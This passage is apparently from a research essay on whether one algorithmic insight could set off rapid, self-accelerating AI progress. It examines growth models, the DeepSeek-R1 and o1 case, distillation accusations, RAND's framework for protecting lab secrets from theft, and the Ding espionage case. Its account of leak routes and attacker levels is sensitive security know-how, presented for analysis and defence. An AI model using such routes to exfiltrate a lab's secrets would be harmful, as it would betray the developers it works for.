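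Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew by about 63 percent a year, simply because labs kept training larger models. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same series of models showed no algorithmic improvement beyond a constant factor of two. Much of the historical progress that looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore come from a single earlier idea, the transformer, becoming more valuable as models grew.

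Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that this pattern could support arguments for or against a software intelligence explosion. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would miss the gains that come only as training runs grow. But a new idea of this kind would bring a much larger gain now than in 2017, because leading labs already train very large models. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2023, it could have brought a several-hundredfold gain as soon as a lab trained a large one.

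The 352-fold figure is uncertain. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, while some leading models have hundreds of billions, and a small error in the trend becomes large when the trend is extended that far. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the original 22,000. Better data, which the study didn't test, and many small improvements could account for the difference. The study covered methods only up to 2023.

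Still, the result is better evidence for large steps than citation counts are, because it measures improvement directly. Hanson's general rule seems to miss how much the transformer mattered, but it fits the following years better. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the core learning algorithm's efficiency probably rose less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30 percent a year. The experiment Patel published also found only a small gain from newer designs.

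Progress over these years came from several sources. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat, a small open project, trained an equally good model for $73 in early 2026. Byrnes divides this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips and 8-fold from better data. These are rough guesses, but none of the four accounts for most of the saving. The comparison leaves out the biggest step, the transformer, because GPT-2 already used it.

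DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024, also combined several ideas: mixture of experts, a more compact way of storing earlier text, and less precise arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its final training run used about 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Epoch AI adds that DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at large scale.

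Byrnes argues that if algorithms improved so little after the transformer, researchers must have got close to the best version of it quickly. He would expect them to exploit the next big idea just as fast, which would make a sudden jump more likely. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and one case can't show how quickly researchers would reach the limits of a completely different approach.

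### How long the big ideas took to pay off

Researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate text. The insight was available to everyone from the start, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-2 until 2019 or ChatGPT until November 2022, more than five years after the paper. Labs spent those years building much larger computer clusters, collecting more text and learning to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

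Reasoning models took about two and a half years to go from an early research result to a widely used product. In 2022, the STaR paper showed that a language model could improve by training on its own successful reasoning. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, and rivals had their own versions within months. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was equivalent to about a 10-fold increase in initial training compute. At the usual 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency, that is about two and a half years of progress, though reasoning models also cost more to run.

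Neither idea set off an explosion, but people did almost all of the research needed to develop them. A lab with thousands of capable AI researchers might work out the details much faster. If it worked ten times as fast, five years of development would take six months. But the lab could not speed up every step that much, because some of the transformer's gains came only with chips that companies still had to manufacture.

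### What a one-off gain does to later progress

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the growth equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

λ measures how strongly extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The table shows how a one-off gain in efficiency changes the growth rate afterwards if β is 0.5.

| One-off gain | If λ = 0.4 | If λ = 0.6 |
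|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7% slower | 7% faster |
| 10-fold | 21% slower | 26% faster |
| 352-fold (the transformer at 2023 scale) | 44% slower | 80% faster |

Suppose a lab's efficiency is doubling every six months when it finds an insight worth a tenfold gain. If λ is 0.6, the next doubling takes about 4.8 months and later ones take even less time. If λ is 0.4, the next doubling takes 7.6 months and later ones take even longer. The insight still lets the lab skip more than three doublings, which may give it an enormous advantage over its rivals, but it doesn't stop the slowdown.

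This calculation may underestimate how much a surprising idea would speed up progress. The equation assumes that a tenfold gain always makes the remaining ideas harder to find, as if the lab had used up many small improvements to get it. A new approach might leave all those improvements available. In that case, ten times as many AI researchers would work on ideas no harder than before, and progress would be 2.5 times as fast at λ = 0.4, or 4 times as fast at λ = 0.6.

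At λ = 0.4, the extra speed would still wear off, but only after efficiency had grown another 10,000-fold. Outside observers could easily mistake this for a self-sustaining explosion, and the difference might hardly matter to a rival trying to catch up.

An insight can turn a fading loop into an accelerating one only by changing the balance between λ and β. Suppose a lab discovers how to coordinate thousands of AI researchers so that they rarely duplicate each other's work, and λ rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Each doubling would then take 7 percent less time than the last, instead of 7 percent more. An insight could also lower β by opening a field in which good ideas run out more slowly.

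An insight that halved the work needed for every future discovery would easily meet Yudkowsky's definition and would speed up progress immediately, but it wouldn't be enough by itself to set off an explosion. Because it would save the same proportion on every problem, each doubling would still take longer or shorter than the last by the same percentage as before.

A small insight could have a much larger effect if it removed the last human bottleneck. Suppose the returns to research are 1.2, but a 10 percent gain in efficiency increases the amount of research by only 5 percent because people still have to choose the experiments. The loop's strength is then 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, below the 1 needed for acceleration. If AI learned to choose experiments as well as people do, the strength could rise to 1.2, even if the discovery that made this possible didn't make any model cheaper to train.

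### Comparing the possible triggers

Four developments could plausibly start or greatly strengthen an explosion. They affect different parts of the loop.

| Possible trigger | What it would change | What might still limit progress |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | Better algorithms would supply more researchers | New ideas getting harder to find too quickly |
| Learning from far less data | Training and testing a new model would cost much less | Human judgement |
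| Learning during use | Improvements would arrive sooner | Slow progress in the underlying algorithms |
| Reliable automatic grading of research | AI could train on research and judge its own results | The cost of large experiments |

Full automation changes the equation most. With a fixed team of human researchers and a β of 0.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency would make later progress 68 percent slower, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find and the team no larger. With AI researchers, progress would be 21 percent slower at λ = 0.4 or 26 percent faster at λ = 0.6, so automation alone may not be enough. Full automation will probably arrive when AI learns the last of many research skills, so it is unlikely to result from one discovery, though one of the other three developments might supply that last skill.

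**Learning from far less data** comes closest to the insight Byrnes has in mind. If training a human-level AI cost $200,000, a lab could run 5,000 full-size tests for $1 billion, which would mostly end the shortage of large experiments. The AI could also learn a newly invented technique from a few examples. But labs would probably use the savings to train even more capable models, making full-size tests expensive again. Learning from less data can therefore start a burst of progress without changing the long-run returns to research.

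Today's models mostly stop changing once training ends, and a lab has to train them again to add new knowledge. A model that could **learn during use** might pick up a lab's methods on the job, as a new employee does, and improve within days. In Burtsev's model, shorter delays make an accelerating loop much faster but cannot start one. Learning during use could still be a trigger if it gave AI the practical judgement that researchers gain from experience. A commenter on Byrnes's post hoped that such systems would learn badly before they learned well, which would give people some warning. Byrnes warns that safety tests would become less reliable, because an AI that failed a test one day might work out the answer later.

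**Reliable automatic grading of research** seems the most likely of the three to supply the missing piece. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics partly because programs such as Lean can check proofs automatically. A lab can have a model attempt a problem many times and train it on the attempts that pass, even if nobody knows the solution. AI research has no comparable check. Current models struggle to tell good research proposals from bad ones, and in Epoch AI's tests they preferred their own work to better work by people. A grader that judged research well would let labs train models directly in research judgement, which AI could then take over from people.

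The history of the transformer shows why that grader will be hard to build. A grader that relied on small experiments would have scored the transformer as a useful improvement but missed most of its eventual value. It could have missed the Chinchilla correction entirely. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Such a grader would reject them. To recognise them, a lab would have to test promising ideas in large training runs, so its supply of chips would again limit how fast it could learn.

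## How can a rival reproduce an insight without stealing it?

Rivals have often reproduced major AI advances within months, without the original code or a full description of the method. They can read a published paper, hire people who know the technique, or work backwards from a product. Sometimes just knowing that an approach works helps. They can also discover the method independently, or train on another lab's outputs without knowing the method at all. The times in the table are rough estimates.

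| Route | What the rival gets | What it still lacks | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | A description of the method | Training data and unreported details | Months to test it and train a new model |
| Hiring | Working knowledge, including what failed | The old employer's code and data | Weeks to months |
| Studying a product | Clues about the method | The details that make it work | Months |
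| Knowing it is possible | A reason to try | The method | Months to years |
| Independent discovery | Its own version of the method | Any assurance that the idea will work | Unpredictable |
| Distillation | Some of the model's behaviour | The method behind it | Can begin on the day of release |

### Publication and hiring

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning model R1, and a peer-reviewed version followed in *Nature* that September. One reviewer said the company "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, thought R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on training language models by trial and error. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so anyone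 repeating the work has to assemble their own.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a lab that instantly understood a competitor's methods would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that other labs' ideas don't spare them most of the research. Publication doesn't necessarily narrow the gap either, because the leading labs also read DeepSeek's papers.

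People who change jobs can pass on unpublished knowledge, such as which promising experiments failed. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) notes that an algorithmic secret may be only a sentence or two long, and that such secrets often move between companies and countries in researchers' heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, warns that employees also give insights away in casual conversation and conference talks. A researcher may take skills and experience to a new employer but not trade secrets or files, a distinction that is hard to apply when the whole secret fits in a sentence.

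Some researchers have moved from labs with a lot of compute to labs with less, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. But the leading labs can usually pay more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. The leading labs may therefore gain more insights than they lose when researchers change jobs.

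### Clues from a released product

A new product shows rivals what a method can do, and its maker usually says something about how it works. In late 2020, Google DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew its broad design but not the detailed architecture, the loss functions or the training techniques. Within seven months the team had built its own version, RoseTTAFold, and the two groups published their papers on the same day. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that it used about half as much training compute. The team was able to reproduce most of the result from the available clues, but the missing details probably mattered too.

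A rival can benefit from learning that a project succeeded, even if it learns nothing about the method. Suppose a lab has twenty plausible research projects and enough chips for two. If a competitor shows that one of the twenty works, the lab can put all its chips into that one and keep going after early failures. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first runner showed it was possible.

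Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, had heard that Anthropic built its own reasoning model within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1. This is hearsay, and two weeks would understate the gap between the companies, since OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Anthropic may also have been working on the problem already.

### Independent discovery

Labs often reach similar ideas at about the same time because they read the same research and face the same problems. The STaR paper, an early step towards reasoning models, had been public since 2022, and by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models use more compute while they answer, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI was first to turn this work into an impressive product, but others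 were close enough to follow quickly.

An idea could stay with its discoverer much longer if nobody else is looking for it, or if testing it takes more compute than rivals have. Epoch AI observes that Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, developed the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. A shortage of compute can lead a smaller lab to look for ideas that save compute, as it did DeepSeek, but such a lab is less likely to find something that works only in very large models.

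Outsiders usually can't tell how much of a follower's work is independent, because the follower has seen the leader's results. The best-documented example is DeepSeek's answer to o1.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) explained that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to improve the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. Accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems, compared with 12 percent for the earlier GPT-4o.

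The announcement included a few sample chains of thought from the preview model but did not describe the training problems, the reward or the learning algorithm. Users of o1 saw only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the full reasoning, including "competitive advantage" and its wish to monitor that reasoning without training it to look acceptable.

DeepSeek therefore knew that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and was worth scaling up, but it had to work out how. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a surprisingly simple approach. DeepSeek started with its own text predictor, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The model earned a reward for a correct final answer and for setting out its work in the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning,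 and DeepSeek skipped the usual first stage, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples.

The learning algorithm, GRPO, came from DeepSeek's own researchers, who had introduced it in 2024. The model answers each question 16 times, and the algorithm compares every answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get 1 point each, and the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, that question doesn't change the model. GRPO uses less computation than the older standard method because it doesn't need a second large model to predict how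 well each answer will turn out.

During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though DeepSeek had not given it examples of either. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand easy-to-read examples and applied reinforcement learning again. It then trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions generated by the partly trained model, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

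Guo and colleagues compared the result with OpenAI's published scores for the December 2024 version of o1:

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

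R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests, where a program can check the answer, but was well behind on factual knowledge. We would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had reproduced the training method but not everything else that went into o1. DeepSeek took about four months to reach this point. Using their own selection of tests, Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 still trailed and that DeepSeek closed the gap with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after the o1 preview.

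### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's outputs?

When R1 came out, press reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them on purpose.

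R1 is unlikely to have learned its reasoning mainly from o1. The base model's training data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared, and OpenAI hid nearly all of o1's reasoning after its release. DeepSeek could still have used o1's final answers, or outputs from older OpenAI models, later in training. Outsiders can't check because the training data is not public. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, could not rule out copying, but he told *Scientific American* that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggest DeepSeek's method is probably good enough without it.

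### What the $294,000 leaves out

DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for R1 is the cost of 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It covers training R1-Zero, creating training examples and training R1. Reports that DeepSeek built R1 for about $300,000 are therefore misleading.

The figure leaves out salaries, preparatory experiments on a smaller model, and the base model, which cost about $6 million, or roughly 20 times as much. Even the $6 million seems to cover only a final training run and not the research needed to design it, because the 2.8 million hours of chip time that Epoch AI reports for DeepSeek-V3 would cost $5.6 million at the same hourly price.

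The small figure is more useful as an estimate of what a copy would cost, which is much less than the cost of developing the method. DeepSeek has described the method and released its models for anyone to download, so a competent team could repeat the last stages for something like $300,000, plus the cost of its staff and training data.

### What distillation copies

Distillation originally used all the probabilities a larger model assigned to possible outputs. In the current dispute, a company usually has only a rival model's answers. Labs also distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

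A model can learn a lot from a small amount of data. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on its 800,000 examples, which contain about 4 billion tokens. The table compares some of these models with R1. The size given for R1 counts only the parts of the network used for each token.

| Model | Size (billions of adjustable numbers) | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
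| Distilled, large | 32 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 | 28.9% | 33.8% |

These student models had an unusual advantage because DeepSeek could give them complete reasoning. A company that distils a rival's product may get only answers and summaries. From this and other evidence, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but doubts that this is enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

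Training on a rival model's answers can copy some of its skills, but the ability to make the next advance is much harder to copy this way. Suppose a lab invents an optimiser that halves the cost of training. A competitor could collect a million answers from the resulting model without finding any trace of the optimiser. Its own model would get better at answering similar questions, but its next training run would cost as much as before. Nor would the competitor learn from the answers how the lab built its practice environments or which experiments failed.

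A distilled model will usually resemble its teacher most on the kinds of questions its makers asked the teacher. To go beyond the teacher, the makers need to run their own reinforcement learning, which takes problems, graders and enough compute. Epoch AI cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that strong reasoning across many settings generally requires this sort of training.

Distillation can still speed up research indirectly. Wildeford and Bearman argue in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that copying a good coding agent helps a company write software, create training data and run experiments. The company would then start its own self-improvement loop from a better position, though without its rival's methods for training the agent.

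### The accusations of 2026

In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published evidence that Chinese companies were distilling their models. Anthropic gave the most detail. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary traffic.

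The requests focused on coding, tool use and long tasks. According to Wildeford and Bearman, companies doing this also ask models to clean up data and to produce better and worse answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to spell out the reasoning behind its answers, which could partly make up for the original chain of thought being hidden. All three American companies said the activity broke their terms of service.

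These numbers indicate a large effort to collect data, but they don't measure how much the data helped. If an exchange with Claude contains about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, 10 million exchanges would give MiniMax 100 billion. That is 25 times the amount DeepSeek used to train its small models, and Lambert thinks it could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. But Wildeford and Bearman, who want the government to sanction the companies, concede that the benefit is "unclear and disputed", partly because another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a lab's own training.

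DeepSeek's denial about R1 came months before these accusations, so it doesn't address them. One reader of Wildeford and Bearman's article objected that the evidence doesn't support their picture of easily stolen capabilities. Another replied that American labs had built their own models by taking other people's work. People have also tried to trace copying through the words and phrases a model overuses. One such analysis could suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google's, but some people similarly suspect Anthropic of training on DeepSeek's data, and Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such evidence.

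Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, testified to the Senate in April 2026 that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. But Toner said several other factors were "at least as important" in helping them keep up. These include the companies' own innovations, the movement of researchers and the theft of secrets. Distillation can shorten or replace some stages of development, mainly the creation of training data, but it can't reproduce a whole model.

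This is an expert's judgement, as nobody has measured the separate contributions. It fits the R1 case well, because DeepSeek published a method others could use to get similar results. Toner also warned that focusing too much on distillation could distract from other threats, and that strict controls would block some legitimate customers.

### How far behind are the followers?

The best recent measurements put the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, about four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but some American companies also release their weights, and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps its best models closed.

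Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and measured the time since the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

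That standard is generous, and the average lag rises to six months if the open model's score must actually be higher. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

Later measurements of particular skills give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for hacking and for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) covers a British government institute's study of hacking skills.

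| What was compared | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, many tests, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, hacking, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK institute, reported by Semafor |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
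| Chinese and American models, many tests, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The true gap in general ability may be larger. Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn four months into nearly eight, though some of the difference could come from outside companies running the open models badly during private tests. Closed labs also don't release all of their best models.

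A single number can hide large differences between skills. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that one model can match another at coding and still be worse at other things. R1 had earlier matched o1 in mathematics but trailed it badly on facts.

### Are secrecy and AI research changing the lag?

Measurements of how long followers take to catch up show no clear trend. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from 2023 to October 2025, slightly shorter than the lag in early 2026. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the catch-up time has roughly halved in each era of AI, and put it at 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents. But 4.8 months is the time it took to match Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and did better on their tests, and open models took six months to match it. Measured against GPT-5.2, the catch-up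 time fell by less than a third.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but DeepSeek still matched much of the model's performance within months because the announcement had already revealed that the approach worked. Keeping the whole model secret would have been more effective. Competitors would have had no product to study or distil and, unless former employees told them, perhaps no reason to think the advance existed.

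So far, competition for customers has limited this kind of secrecy. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, while Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Fable model in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together now release a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first era, so rivals get new clues much more often. The remaining delay can still hide part of a lead. Suppose a closed lab releases a model four months after finishing it, and an open lab releases a comparable model four months later, as soon as it is finished. The closed lab finished its model eight months before the open lab did, although the releases were only four months apart.

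AI may shorten these lags by helping followers rebuild a known method. Agents can already write the code for a research project and run its experiments, which is much of the work once a paper has explained the idea. They are less useful when the idea is secret. In Epoch AI's test, models failed to reinvent a training technique they had not seen. No one has yet reliably measured how much time agents save a follower.

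The same tools also help the leader. A lab with ten times a follower's compute can run many more AI researchers, even if both have models of similar quality. Epoch AI thinks this advantage is small today but could widen the gap within the next few years.

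## How plausible is the theft of an insight?

A capable intelligence service could probably steal an important insight from a leading AI lab if it made a serious effort. The insight may be only a few sentences long, hundreds of people may know it, and copying it leaves the original in place. However, the public record includes only one proven theft of AI documents, one reported intrusion, and some unproven accusations. It contains no confirmed case in which a stolen training method changed which lab was ahead.

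### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

A model with 500 billion adjustable numbers takes up several hundred gigabytes, roughly a hundred million times more than the few kilobytes needed for a page describing a new training technique. A lab can keep the model on a few servers and watch for large transfers, but these measures do little to protect the page.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich et al., RAND, July 2026) extends an earlier RAND report on protecting weights. The earlier report defines five levels of security, and even the second requires a lab to keep weights off laptops. A lab can't do the same with a technique its researchers use every day, because the technique is in their code, documents, messages, slides and memories.

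The researchers list 44 routes by which an insight could leak, in nine groups. These include breaking into computers, bribing or pressuring staff, eavesdropping, getting into buildings and compromising suppliers. Most of the routes also threaten model weights, but six are new, mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking. An overheard conversation could reveal an entire insight, whereas it might help someone stealing weights with only one step of a long operation.

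Another risk is that a coding assistant with access to all of a lab's code might reveal a secret to an employee who isn't supposed to know it. As AI does more of the research, its instructions and working notes will contain more of the lab's secrets. RAND also recommends controls on using insights as training data, since a model trained on them might repeat them.

Protecting insights doesn't replace protecting weights, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

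### What makes an insight easy to steal

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an insight's exposure to theft depends on its size and complexity, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can detect it. The Chinchilla correction fits in one sentence, so anyone who heard it before publication could have passed it on. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to steal.

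Outsiders could see from o1's behaviour that OpenAI had taught a model to reason at length, but a subtle change to the training procedure might leave no visible trace in the product. That would make the change harder to imitate, so a rival that wanted it might have few options besides theft.

A thief would also want an insight more if it works well in other labs' models and stays useful for longer before someone else discovers it or finds something better. A rival gains little from spending a year stealing a technique that it would have found on its own in three months.

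Even the most valuable insights may be easy to steal. Participants in RAND's study said that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The number of people who know a secret matters a great deal. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If *n* people know it and they act independently,

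chance of a leak within a year = 1 − 0.999^*n*

If each person who knows the insight independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 3 percent with 30 people and 95 percent with 3,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, and the real risk could be higher because a spy would look for the person most likely to talk. At 1 in 100 per person, a group of 30 would have a 26 percent chance of a leak.

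*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses similar reasoning to argue that labs could protect their secrets. It says that thousands of people across the labs have access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. But it estimates that only dozens of people at a given lab need the details of a particular breakthrough, and the lab could vet and monitor that smaller group closely.

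Aschenbrenner's example is quantitative trading firms, which keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give away the essentials in an hour. This suggests that an AI lab could keep an insight from commercial rivals. It is weaker evidence that a lab could keep one from foreign governments, which have more ways to pressure people and more reason to want a decisive AI insight than a trading strategy.

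### Five levels of attack and defence

RAND matches each level of security to an attacker with a certain amount of money, time and skill.

| Level | Attack it is meant to stop | Main additions for protecting insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Few beyond the basic protection for weights |
| 2 | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it; staff training and exit procedures |
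| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Formal compartments for secret work, labelled documents, monitoring for insider threats |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Isolated networks and secure rooms; limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's resources | Isolated sites, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly living on site |

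The main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing secret work so that few people know all of it. At level 2 this is an informal habit. By level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy working at the lab should be able to reach only one of them. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the first two levels mostly ordinary good practice, and most leading developers may already have many of these measures. They think level 3 is probably achievable within a normal company. They did not inspect the labs, so we can't tell from their work how secure a particular lab is. But if most labs are at level 2 or 3, we shouldn't expect them to stop a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency.

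The countries with the strongest cyber capabilities can each carry out more than 100 level 4 operations a year, and a lab on the verge of automating AI research would be an obvious target. Even level 5 security offers no guarantee, because RAND defines it only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

A spy agency that started work only after one lab pulled ahead could be too late, because the larger operations in the table take a year or more and the fastest part of an intelligence explosion might take months. But an agency that already had a source inside the lab could act at once, and RAND assumes that the strongest attackers have spent decades building up their access.

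### What the 20 experts thought

RAND's ratings come from 20 experts in AI research, safety, hardware and security. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the rest contributed separately. The experts answered yes or no on whether attackers of different strengths could use each route and whether defences could reduce the risk. RAND combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5, then compared attack with defence to find where the proposed security was too weak or stricter than necessary.

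The experts worried most about spying through people, including staff who accidentally give something away. They thought even the weakest attackers could use several routes, such as misconfigured systems and poorly managed staff departures, because these depend more on a lab's mistakes than on an attacker's skill.

The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels of security but disagreed about the higher ones. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential against a determined state. The intelligence experts probably know more about what states can do, but much of that knowledge is secret, so outsiders can't easily check it.

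A high rating means that most of the experts considered a route feasible, not that anyone is likely to try it or succeed. The group had only twenty people, and people who work in security may be quicker than others to see threats. The workshop also took place more than a year before publication, when AI agents were much weaker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to estimate how much damage the theft of a particular insight would do, and they warn that their list of routes is incomplete.

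### The Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets took place at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

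A jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding received a prison sentence of one year minus a day and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

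Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions don't require the same proof as a criminal conviction, so they don't settle whether the state was involved, which the prosecution failed to prove.

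The case shows that one employee could take a large amount of secret material from a major AI developer over about a year. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A more careful theft might have lasted longer or escaped notice.

The Ding case is weaker evidence about the theft of a decisive training method. Ding took information about Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Copying this bulky engineering material left records that investigators could use. A researcher who remembered one good idea would leave no such trail. The convictions are also for taking the secrets, which prosecutors can prove without showing that anyone built a working system with them.

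### The OpenAI arrest and the Apple lawsuit

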